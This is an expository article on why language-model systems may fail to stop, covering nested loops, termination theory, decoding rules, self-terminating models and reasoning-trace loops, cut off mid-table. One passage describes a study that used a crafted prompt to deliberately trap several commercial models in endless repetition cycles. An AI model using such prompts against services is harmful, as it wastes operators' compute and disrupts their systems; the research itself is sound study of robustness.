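# Why language-model systems may fail to stop, and what step, token and time budgets guarantee

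## The loops inside a language-model system and what it means for each to stop

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and research agents all consist of such a model and an ordinary program that runs it in loops. The program runs the model once for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply, and again whenever a call fails, a tool returns a result or a new task arrives. A computation terminates if it stops after finitely many steps. A language-model run that never terminates keeps costing money, occupying machines and, if it has tools, changing files. Operators therefore set budgets, which limit the steps, tokens or seconds a run may use. Whether a budget provides a useful guarantee or only cuts the run off at an arbitrary point depends on which loop it limits and what "stop" is meant to mean.

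### From one token to a whole reply

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of open models, describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. On average, a token covers just under four characters of English text.

A forward pass is one run of the network over its input. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) treats it as a fixed function that maps a string of tokens to a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The context window is the largest number of tokens that fits into one pass. A decoding rule then picks the next token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program around the model adds the chosen token to the input and runs another pass. This loop, called autoregressive generation,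 ends when the decoding rule selects the end token, a special token that marks the end of the text, or when the program stops the loop.

The context window doesn't necessarily limit how much text a model can generate. When the text outgrows the window, the program can either stop or apply a rule for what the model sees from then on (context management). Cui and colleagues describe two common rules. A sliding window drops the oldest token each time a new one arrives. A summarising rule replaces earlier text with a shorter version, as the compaction commands in several coding agents do. Under either rule, even a model with a small window can generate text forever.

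### Why a forward pass always ends

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer receives one vector (a list of numbers) per token, mixes information between positions by an operation called attention, multiplies the results by large matrices and passes them to the next layer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, and every pass goes through all 80, whatever the input. The pass contains no "repeat until" loop, so anyone who knows the model's dimensions and the length of the input can count the operations before the pass begins.

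*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) shows that a pass takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, plus a term for attention, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 70 billion parameters needs about 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

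Attention adds computation that grows with the length of the preceding text. *AgentTTS* (2025) puts it at 4LDt operations for each new token, where L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors and t the number of preceding tokens. With Llama 3's 80 layers and vectors of length 8,192, that is about 2.6 million operations for every preceding token. After 1,000 tokens, attention takes less than 2% as many operations as the parameters do, and the two are equal at roughly 53,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues use a coefficient half as large, which would move the crossing point to about 107,000. The difference doesn't affect termination, because both formulas limit the operations in a pass. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the larger formula would give at most 4.8 × 10¹¹ operations in total to produce one new token, whatever the text contains.

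This bounds the arithmetic but not the time, since a chip can fail or a request can sit in a queue. On working hardware the time is short. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) reached 29 milliseconds per generated token with a 540-billion-parameter model on 64 chips. They also separate two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass, then generates the reply in a sequential loop with one pass for each new token.

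### Models that choose how deep to go

Some models do contain a loop inside the pass. They apply the same layers repeatedly, and a learned component chooses how many times.

The idea goes back at least to *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016). The network in that paper has an extra output, the halting unit, which produces a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network adds these numbers and moves on once the total reaches 0.99. That rule alone does not guarantee a stop. If the unit produced 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, and kept halving, the total would never pass 0.8. Graves also observed that a network without constraints tends to "ponder" each input for as long as possible, because further computation lets it avoid errors. He added a penalty for computation during training and, separately, an optional hard limit on the number of updates, which he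 set to 100 in most experiments. The trained networks used far fewer than 100 updates, and the limit mattered mainly early in training, before the halting unit had learned anything.

Recent looped language models have a built-in limit on the number of loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a family of models that run their stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, a gate gives a probability of exiting at that point, and the model exits at the first loop where the accumulated probability reaches a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 20% every time and the threshold is 50%, the accumulated probability is 20% after one loop, 36% after two and 48.8% after three, which is still below the threshold. The fourth loop receives all the remaining probability by definition, so the total reaches 100% and the model must exit.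 *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) enforces its limit more directly. After the last permitted iteration, its design doesn't run the component that chooses whether to continue.

So the pass still has a known maximum, now a few times larger, provided that the code enforces it. This maximum is as much a setting as a property of the weights, and Zhu and colleagues also ran their models for more loops than they had used in training. When *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) forced Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a model built for exactly two loops, to stop after one, the pass still ended on schedule, but the text became degenerate and the model's scores fell to zero.

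### One request and six loops

Suppose a developer types "fix this failing test" into a coding agent. The innermost loop writes the reply one token at a time. At each step the network assigns a probability to the end token, and the loop stops when the decoding rule selects that token. Nothing forces the rule to select it, and *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of models that have a positive probability of generating forever.

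Many models write a reasoning trace before the reply, working text in which the model might compare explanations for the failure. The same loop of one pass per token produces the trace, but the trace ends with a different marker and tends to be much longer than the reply. No test runs and no file changes while the model writes the trace, so again only the model's output can end the loop.

A retry loop surrounds both of these and has little to do with the model. If a call fails because the provider is overloaded or the connection drops, fixed code determines whether to send it again. In one variant, the code retries when the reply has the wrong format, so the model's output can also keep the loop going.

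A tool call is a piece of model output that specifies an action, such as reading a file, editing a line or running the tests. The scaffold, the ordinary program around the model, carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. One such cycle is a step. A common rule is to stop at the first output that contains no tool call. The rule is fixed code, but when it stops the loop depends on the model's output, which in turn depends on the tool results. If a test still fails, for example, the model is likely to make another edit.

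Tools can have loops of their own. The failing test may fail because the program under test never returns. The scaffold then waits, the model is idle and no step completes. A system that can run Python programs can hang in any way a program can, and Cui and colleagues note that it can also compute anything a computer can, whatever model it uses.

A tool call may start a sub-agent, which has its own model calls and steps. For example, the first agent might hand over the search for the faulty function and wait for an answer. The model's output contains the request for a sub-agent, and fixed code determines whether to grant it and whether sub-agents may start others. If they may, the run becomes a tree of agents, and a counter for one agent does not include the work of the others.

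The last loop is the series of runs. Each run is started by an outside event, such as the developer typing "continue" the next morning, a nightly timer, or a new commit. Every run may end properly while the series has no end. This loop is no longer separate from the earlier ones if the agent's own commit triggers the next run, because the agent's output then restarts it. Any route by which the result of one model or tool call leads to another call is a feedback path, and this one passes through a version-control server that the scaffold may have no information about.

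Limits on nested loops multiply. With at most 4,000 tokens per reply, three attempts per call and 20 steps, a run makes at most 240,000 generating passes, which at 29 milliseconds each is just under two hours of generation. If any one of the three loops has no limit, the total number of passes has no limit either, however strict the other two are.

### Four things that "it terminates" can mean

The strongest claim is that a system stops within a bound known before the run starts. A forward pass meets this standard, and so does a loop whose code exits after 20 cycles, as long as each cycle ends.

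A weaker claim is that the system always stops, though nobody knows a bound. An agent that gets a list of failing tests from a tool and makes one attempt at each will reach the end of the list if each attempt ends, but the list's length is unknown until the tool returns. A bound can exist even when it is unknown. *Weighted Programming* (2022) proves that if a program has finitely many options at each step and always stops from a given starting point, then its runs from that point have a maximum length. The proof relies on the fact that an infinite tree whose every node has finitely many branches must contain an infinite path (Kőnig's lemma). Text generation has finitely many options at each step because the vocabulary is finite, so if every possible continuation of a prompt ends, there is a longest one, even if no one can find out how long it is.

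Outside input can leave a loop without an upper bound on its steps, even if the loop always stops. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (2023) discusses an instruction, written x := ?, that sets x to any natural number. A program that executes it and then counts down from x to zero always stops, but there is no maximum number of steps it can take. In a scaffold, a tool that may return a list of any length behaves like that instruction.

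The third claim is that the system stops with probability one, or almost surely. The standard example, which *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) also uses, is tossing a fair coin until it lands heads. An endless run of tails is conceivable but has probability zero. Retrying a call that fails half the time, independently at each attempt, is the same process. The chance of needing more than 20 attempts is about one in a million, so it will happen in a service that makes millions of these calls a day. The claim also depends on the assumed probabilities. If the access key has expired, every attempt fails and the loop never ends.

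The fourth claim is that the average running time is finite. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, compute that average by adding up the probabilities that the program is still running after k steps, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For the coin this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 tosses. A finite average implies stopping with probability one, but the converse is false. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana give the example of the symmetric random walk, which stops with probability one but has an infinite average running time.

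Suppose the coding agent starts with one failing test, and each edit either repairs a test or breaks another, with equal probability. The agent stops when no tests fail, and there is an unlimited supply of tests to break. The number of failing tests then follows the random walk and reaches zero with probability one. But about 8% of runs are still going after 100 edits and 0.8% after 10,000, and these probabilities shrink so slowly that the average number of edits is infinite. If 60% of edits repair a test instead of 50%, the average drops to five. In both cases, a run can exceed any fixed number of edits.

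The word "bounded" can mislead in this literature. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana call a program "bounded" if its *expected* running time stays below a single fixed number, whatever choices are made outside the program's control. The coin-tossing program is bounded in this sense, yet it can run longer than any given number of steps.

### Step, token and wall-clock budgets

A step budget limits how many cycles of model call and tool calls the scaffold may run. A token budget limits how many tokens a single generation or a whole run may use. A wall-clock budget limits how long a run may last in real time. Truncation means ending a run because one of these budgets has run out rather than because the work is finished.

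Step, token and time budgets count different things, so they catch different failures. An endless reasoning trace uses tokens and time but never completes a step. A test that hangs uses only time. A limit supports the first of the four claims only if it is an enforced budget, one that code applies and the model's output cannot change. An instruction in the prompt to finish within 20 steps is an advisory budget. It may well change how the model behaves, but it does not cap any of the loops.

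## Checking whether text generation ends by itself

The innermost loop is guaranteed to end by itself if the model keeps the end token's probability high enough and the decoding rule keeps that token among its candidates. Transformers meet the first condition under mild assumptions. Most real systems still lack the guarantee, because greedy decoding and the usual forms of sampling can discard the end token at every step.

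### How probability leaks into endless text

A model's next-token probabilities add up to one at each step, but the probabilities of all finite texts can add up to less than one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a coin whose first toss is fair. If it lands heads, every later toss is also heads and the sequence never ends. If it lands tails, each later step either adds another tails or ends the sequence, with equal probability. The finite sequences therefore have a total probability of 1/2, and the endless run of heads has the other 1/2.

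A model is tight if the probabilities of all its finite texts sum to one. Sampling from a tight model without excluding any tokens stops with probability one. Du and colleagues give an example of a two-letter model that is not tight. It always starts with a. After an a, it writes another a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 and ends with probability 0.1. After a b, it can only write another b. Every text that ends therefore consists only of a's, and the probabilities of these texts are 0.1, 0.7 × 0.1, 0.7² × 0.1 and so on. They sum to 0.1 / (1 − 0.7) = 1/3, so the model reaches a b and never stops with probability 2/3.

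If the model instead ends after a b with probability 0.1 and writes another b with probability 0.9, the total probability of all finite texts rises to one. Du and colleagues prove that a model with finitely many states is tight, meaning that it ends with probability one, exactly when every state that generation can reach has some path to the end. Older models that took their probabilities from word counts in a collection of texts are always tight, because each of their states comes from a text that ended.

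A neural network can have infinitely many states, and then generation may never stop even if an ending is always possible. Du and colleagues construct a recurrent network, which carries a running state from one token to the next, and give it a one-letter alphabet. The state grows by one with each letter, and a text that has reached t letters ends there with probability 1/(eᵗ + 1). That is 50% at the start, 27% after one letter, 12% after two and about 0.005% after ten. The probability never reaches zero, yet the finite texts have a total probability of only about 0.702, so roughly 30% of generations run forever. Almost all the endings come within the first few letters, and a text that has reached ten letters has less than one chance in 10,000 of ever ending.

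A model can be tight, meaning that it ends with probability 1, even if it cannot end at some steps. For example, a model is tight if it ends with probability 0.1 at each even step it reaches and cannot end at odd steps.

Tightness depends on how fast the end probability falls. Let pₜ be the probability that generation ends at step t, given that it has not ended before. The chance of getting past step T is then

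(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T).

This product shrinks to zero if some pₜ equals one or if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite. Otherwise it approaches a positive number, which is the probability that the text never ends. The network with end probability 1/(eᵗ + 1) has a finite sum, because its terms shrink by a factor of almost three at each step.

Du and colleagues' example of a slower fall is a recurrent network with end probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, so 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. These numbers also approach zero, but their sum is infinite and the network is tight. The chance of continuing at step t is 1 − 1/(t + 1) = t/(t + 1), so the chance of passing step T is

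1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

since each numerator cancels the denominator before it. About one generation in 1,000 passes step 1,000, and about one in a million passes step 1,000,000. These chances add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite value, so the average length is infinite, as it is for the symmetric random walk.

Nobody can compute pₜ directly for a real model, because it is an average over every possible text of length t − 1. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 16 billion texts of length two. Du and colleagues offer a more practical test. A model passes if its end probability at step t is at least f(t) whatever the preceding text, and the sum f(1) + f(2) + … is infinite. Any constant lower bound above zero is enough.

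### Why transformers pass the test

Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers has a constant floor, and is therefore tight. They do this by bounding the size of the vectors inside the network. The vocabulary is finite and the vectors that encode position have bounded entries, so all the input vectors lie within some fixed distance of zero. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of vectors, which stays within that distance no matter how many vectors are averaged. The remaining operations in a layer are continuous and act on one vector at a time, so they turn a bounded region into another bounded region. After the last layer, the vectors still lie in a bounded region that does not depend on the length of the text.

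The final operation is the softmax, which turns each token's score into a probability by raising e to the power of the score and dividing by the sum of the results for all tokens. Every token therefore gets a probability above zero. The end token's probability varies continuously over a closed and bounded region, so it has a smallest value there, which is also above zero.

The result depends on the model having a fixed number of layers, continuous activation functions, a finite vocabulary, bounded position vectors and a softmax output. In a recurrent network, the number of operations grows with the text, which is how the state in the 0.702 example could grow without limit. However, recurrent networks whose activation functions have bounded output are tight too. Du and colleagues note that the proof doesn't cover output formulas that can give a token a probability of exactly zero. The guarantee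 also doesn't hold while a program blocks the end token to force a minimum length. Finally, the proof assumes exact numbers, whereas 32-bit arithmetic rounds e⁻¹¹⁰ to zero.

A fixed context window allows a simpler argument. If the model's input never exceeds w tokens, there are only finitely many possible inputs and so only finitely many end probabilities. If all of them are positive, the smallest is a positive lower bound at every step. This argument works for any network with a softmax output whose only input is its window, even if that window slides.

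### How little a floor can promise

If the end probability never falls below some x > 0, the chance that generation continues past T tokens is at most (1 − x)ᵀ, which approaches zero as T grows. The average length is at most 1/x. Plain sampling from a transformer therefore stops with probability one and, unlike the 1/(t + 1) network, has a finite average length.

How useful this bound is depends on x. If x = 0.001, the chance of passing 10,000 tokens is at most about 0.005%. If x = 0.000001, the bound on the chance of passing 100,000 tokens is about 90%, so the model could still pass that length most of the time. The bound drops below 1% only after about 4.6 million tokens, which takes about 37 hours at 29 milliseconds per token.

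The theorem on transformers proves that x exists but doesn't give its value. Du and colleagues derive an explicit lower bound for recurrent networks, and it also applies to transformers because the algebra uses only the softmax. If there are V other tokens and none of their scores can exceed the end token's score by more than d, the end token's probability is at least 1/(1 + V·eᵈ). With V = 128,000 and d = 10, that is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The average length is then at most about 2.8 billion tokens, which would take more than two and a half years to generate at the same speed.

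Real texts end much sooner, since the end probability is usually far above its floor. But the floor has to hold even for the text where ending is least likely, and the model may tend to keep producing such text, for example by repeating a phrase. An operator can use the theorem to rule out endless text under plain sampling, but not to choose the size of a budget.

### Decoding rules that drop the end token

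Plain sampling sometimes draws very improbable tokens, so in practice text is usually generated with rules that discard them. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, since it keeps only the most probable token at each step. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable of them. Each of these rules can also discard the end token.

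The repaired two-letter model either stops with probability one or never stops, depending on one setting in the program that calls it. After an *a*, its probabilities are 0.7 for *a*, 0.2 for *b* and 0.1 for the end token. After a *b*, they are 0.9 for *b* and 0.1 for the end token. Plain sampling stops with probability one, but greedy decoding writes *a* forever, as Du and colleagues point out. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 also never stops, because the end token is never a candidate. After an *a*, it keeps *a* and *b*, which have a total probability of 0.9, and after a *b* it keeps only *b*. With a threshold of 0.95, it has to keep every token, so generation stops with probability one.

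*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) calls a decoding rule incomplete if it considers only part of the vocabulary. The paper proves that there is a model that stops with probability one under plain sampling but generates endless text with probability one under any rule that drops at least the lowest-ranked token.

The proof constructs the model as a recurrent network whose state values always lie between −1 and 1. The output weights make the end token's score negative and every other token's score positive at every step, so the end token always ranks last. Because the state values are bounded, the scores are bounded too, and the end token's probability never falls below a fixed positive value. Plain sampling therefore eventually draws the end token, but a rule that drops the last-ranked token can never draw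 it.

This shows that endless text is possible, but not how often a trained model produces it. To find out, Welleck and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on sentences from Wikipedia, gave them the first ten tokens of a sentence and let them continue. No experiment can observe an endless text, so they counted continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sentence. They tested basic recurrent networks with the tanh activation function and LSTMs, which have extra components for keeping information over long stretches. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

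| Decoding rule | Tanh network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Greedy | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam search, 2 texts | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam search, 4 texts | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |

As the theory predicts, the rates fall when the rule keeps more candidates. Transformers have the same problem. When Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, on Wikipedia text and decoded greedily, 37.91% of continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens. That is much lower than the 1,500-token limit, so some of these texts might have ended a little later.

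### Putting the end token back

The simplest repair is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step, even when top-k or nucleus sampling would have dropped it. Its probability is then at least as high as under the model, so the model's floor still applies. Welleck and colleagues measured non-termination rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for the modified nucleus rule with a threshold of 0.2, and attribute the remaining cases to the finite limit of 1,500 tokens. An operator who controls the decoding code can make this change without retraining the model. However, it guarantees no more than the floor does, so the text can still repeat itself for a long time before the end token is sampled. The change also does not help with greedy decoding.

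Their other repair changes the model to a self-terminating one. At each step, the network outputs a factor of at most 1 − ε, where ε is a small number chosen in advance. The probability of continuing is the product of all the factors so far, so the probability of ending rises with each step and is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps.

For greedy decoding, this gives the strongest kind of termination guarantee, a token limit that anyone can compute before the run. Once the end token's probability exceeds 1/2, no other token can be more probable, so greedy decoding must pick the end token. That happens after at most about 0.69/ε tokens, so a model with ε = 0.001 stops within about 693 tokens whatever the prompt.

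The measurements fit this arithmetic. With ε = 0.001, none of the tanh network's greedy continuations reached 1,500 tokens. With ε = 0.0001, where the limit is about 6,900 tokens, 0.02% of continuations reached 1,500. For GPT-2, Welleck and colleagues used ε = 0.0025, which implies a limit of about 277 tokens, and the share of texts reaching 500 tokens fell from 37.91% to zero.

The change also made GPT-2 worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are poorer, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. In *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) suspect that the steadily rising end probability is the cause. In natural text, the end probability should instead be high after a full stop and, if the text goes on, drop sharply in the middle of the next sentence.

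Their version keeps only the rising floor. The end probability at step t is f + λ(1 − f), where f = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. The end probability can therefore rise or fall between steps, but never below f. Since f approaches one, Choi and colleagues prove that text ends under greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and nucleus sampling. The greedy limit of about 0.69/ε tokens still holds.

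With ε = 0.00001, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69, against 20.72 for the ordinary model and 21.16 for the self-terminating model of Welleck and colleagues at the same ε. That ε puts the greedy limit at about 69,000 tokens, and the floor is only 1% after 1,000 tokens, so it is unsurprising that 23% of their model's greedy texts passed 1,000 tokens. The share for the ordinary model was 27%, a difference well within the spread between training runs. Increasing ε to 0.0005 cut their model's share to 7% but raised its perplexity to 21.63. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 tokens is too short to show what happens in the long run. They followed their smaller recurrent networks to around 100,000 tokens, where the share of unfinished texts fell to zero for both kinds of self-terminating model but not for the ordinary networks.

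A counter in the surrounding program could also stop every text at 693 tokens, without retraining the model or worsening perplexity. The argument for building the limit into the model is that the network trains with the floor in place and can learn to finish before the floor forces it to. These experiments cannot show how well that works in a model of current size, because Choi and colleagues used the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. That model also lacks the later training that teaches chat models to end their replies.

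### When a cycle is certain to last forever

Greedy decoding is also deterministic, which helps with termination. Given the same input, it always picks the same token. Many programs select greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero. The scores are divided by the temperature before the softmax, so a lower temperature concentrates more of the probability on the top token.

*Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2025) uses this property to determine exactly when a repeating text will never end. The paper assumes a sliding window of w tokens. Suppose the output starts with b tokens of ordinary text and then keeps repeating the same c tokens. The paper's theorem states that, at temperature zero, generation never ends if and only if this cycle is still unbroken after b + c + w tokens of output.

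With five opening tokens (b), a cycle of three (c) and a window of 8,192 (w), the threshold is b + w + c = 8,200 tokens. After the first b + w tokens, the prompt and the opening text have left the window, which now contains only the cycle. The model then chooses c more tokens, each from a window that starts at a different point in the cycle. If all c choices continue the cycle, the window is the same as it was c tokens earlier, so a deterministic rule must repeat those choices forever. While any of the prompt or opening text is still in the window, it could lead the model to break the cycle, even after a thousand repetitions.

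Under these assumptions, every endless text eventually becomes a cycle. There are only finitely many ways to fill a window of w tokens, so a text that never ends must return to a window it has had before, and everything after that repeats. The number of possible windows is too large for this to put a useful limit on how long the text can run before it repeats. But by the theorem, if a cycle has passed the threshold, stopping the run loses nothing, because all further output is already known. The proof requires the hardware to return the same result for the same input every time.

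Above temperature zero, a cycle is no longer certain to continue forever, but it still may. With plain sampling, the end token's probability still has a floor, so the cycle must eventually break. With nucleus sampling, whether it breaks depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the model gives the next token of the cycle a probability of 0.95, that token is the only candidate, and sampling is as deterministic as greedy decoding. Hammouri and colleagues also found that cycles reinforce themselves. In GPT-4o, the probability of the repeated token moved towards one as the repetition continued. In one of their experiments at temperature 1, a model with a window of about 8,000 tokens generated more than 250,000 tokens, and the cycle persisted.

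A 2024 study tested how easily someone could cause such cycles on purpose. It used one crafted prompt, filled in with each of 100 random words, at temperature zero. The prompt caused a cycle for 97% of the words with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, 91% with Gemma 2 9B, 44% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these figures don't describe current models. The results also showed no simple trend from older to newer models, since GPT-4o was easier to trap in a cycle than an older version of GPT-4.

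For GPT-4o, a "success" also falls short of what the theorem requires, because the service cut every reply at 4,096 tokens. The window held 128,000, so the output never came near the threshold. Hammouri and colleagues observed a cycle that was still running when the provider's limit ended it. A reply that hits such a limit does stop, but the program that requested it receives thousands of tokens of repetition and a notice that the reply reached the length limit.

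Cycles also arose when the prompt wasn't designed to cause one particular repetition. Hammouri and colleagues set up systems that looked up passages in a collection of company emails and added them to the model's prompt. They asked nonsensical questions and told the model to answer in fewer than 100 tokens, using words picked at random from those passages. About 0.1% of the questions led to a cycle despite the instruction to keep the answer short. In every such case the retrieved passages contained repeated text, which is common in email because headers and greetings recur. The rate doesn't carry over to ordinary questions because the task was unusual.

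## Telling endless reasoning from long reasoning

A reasoning trace ends when the decoding rule selects the marker that closes it. Until then, the operator sees only a growing text and must guess whether an answer will come. Length is a poor guide because hard problems also need long traces.

A trace can fail to end because the model repeats the same words, repeats the same idea in new words, or keeps checking an answer it has already reached. A short program can detect repeated words from the text alone. Detecting repeated ideas requires a statistical classifier, which usually needs access to the network's internal values and makes many mistakes. Needless checking is the hardest to detect during the run, because it requires knowing whether the answer is already right.

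### How often reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared in it at least 20 times.

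The criterion is strict because mathematical text repeats itself even when a model is not looping. When Pipis and colleagues loosened it to a 10-gram that appears 10 times, the share of QwQ-32B's greedy responses classified as looping rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser criterion had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that needed the same algebraic expression many times.

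With greedy decoding, all nine models looped in some responses. The rates were highest for small distilled models, which are trained on text written by a larger model (the teacher). OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%.

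Models also generally looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which looped more on easy problems. It often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

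The student loops more often than its teacher, which suggests that loops come from errors in learning. A student that copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher.

### Why a model keeps going back

Reasoning models write traces with many steps back, such as restating a fact or starting again. These steps are easier to learn than the correct next step of a proof. Pipis and colleagues prove a result about what happens when a student model learns from such text (Proposition 3.1).

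Suppose that at some point the training traces go back with probability 0.2 and take the correct step forward with probability 0.8. The correct step is one of five, all equally common, and the student cannot predict which one a given problem requires. The student that best fits the training data therefore gives each forward step a probability of 0.8 / 5 = 0.16 and the step back 0.2. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable step, so it goes back, arrives at the same point with the same probabilities, and goes back again, never getting past that point.

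If the training traces go back with probability p, and the student can't distinguish between n forward steps and so splits the remaining probability evenly among them, greedy decoding goes back whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.2 and three such steps, each gets about 0.27, so the model moves forward, though often in the wrong direction. With four, each forward step ties with the step back, and with five or more, the model loops.

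The same example shows why a higher temperature reduces looping without making traces short. At temperature 0.1, this student goes back about 65% of the time. At temperature 1, it goes back only 20% of the time, so it soon escapes, but it takes the correct step only 16% of the time. If every wrong step eventually leads back to the same point, the student needs 1/0.16 = 6.25 attempts on average to take the correct step, compared with 1.25 for a student that had learned the training data perfectly.

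A real transformer also has its earlier attempts in its context, so it might learn to avoid this trap. To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters to walk through a small graph. Each walk begins at a start node, moves to a junction with five branches and has to reach the end of one particular branch. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The model learned every move except the choice at the junction. With greedy decoding, many of its walks went back and forth between the start and the junction, and only 5.48% reached the goal, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random.

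In a variant, the training walks also explored wrong branches. At temperature 1, the model's walks then averaged 67.4 tokens, against 24.6 for a perfect learner, and about 72% of them reached the goal within the token limit. (Pipis and colleagues retrained these small models after finding an error in the original experiment, so earlier versions of the paper give other figures.)

Pipis and colleagues also found a real trace that fits the explanation. An AIME problem pairs 12 letters into six two-letter words and asks for the probability that the last word in alphabetical order contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B started well but then kept repeating that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order. When the researchers cut the trace just before its final loop and had both models continue greedily, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled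 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained an insight needed for the solution, compared with one of the student's.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second graph experiment, each training walk picked one of five branches with equal probability, followed it to the end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's errors were only around 0.05, but they persisted. In about 80% of cases, the most probable branch at one visit to the junction was also the most probable at the next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable branch, so even a slight preference made the model repeat the same branch often. On average, the model entered its most visited branch almost 12 times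 per walk, and only 44% of walks reached the goal.

Because these errors are small, raising the temperature removes nearly all of their effect. At the positive temperatures Pipis and colleagues tested, about 99% of walks reached the goal. At temperature 1, the walks averaged 29.6 tokens, compared with 29.9 for the training process. How well raising the temperature works therefore depends on how much the model has failed to learn. OpenThinker3's traces on real problems resemble the harder case, since they remained longer than the teacher's even at high temperatures.

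The greedy loops disappeared when the training walks were slightly less likely to re-enter a branch. The model learned to avoid branches it had visited and never entered one twice under greedy decoding.

In real traces, a persistent error appears as the same mistake made in each new attempt. On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake about the sum of some digits, reached a contradiction, started again, and repeated the mistake five more times. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measures how often models return to a step they have already found to be wrong. Among failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, this happened in 83% of greedy traces from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and in 52% from one with 7 billion. Nucleus sampling reduced the shares to 48% and 38%.

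Once a model starts repeating itself exactly, each repetition tends to make another more likely, as Hammouri and colleagues saw in GPT-4o. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect in their graph experiment by including an endless loop as one in every thousand training examples. The model behaved normally at first, but after it had gone back a few times, the probability of going back again rose towards one.

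### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. Others require the model to track a changing situation, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is telling the truth.

Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. Since repeating digits can be correct, as in 1/7 = 0.142857142857…, they counted a numerical loop only if the repeating part exceeded 500 tokens. No problem in the set requires more than 500 digits.

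The table lists some of the tested models and the share of LoopBench problems on which each looped. The six open models, listed first, ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens. The two closed models ran with their providers' default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
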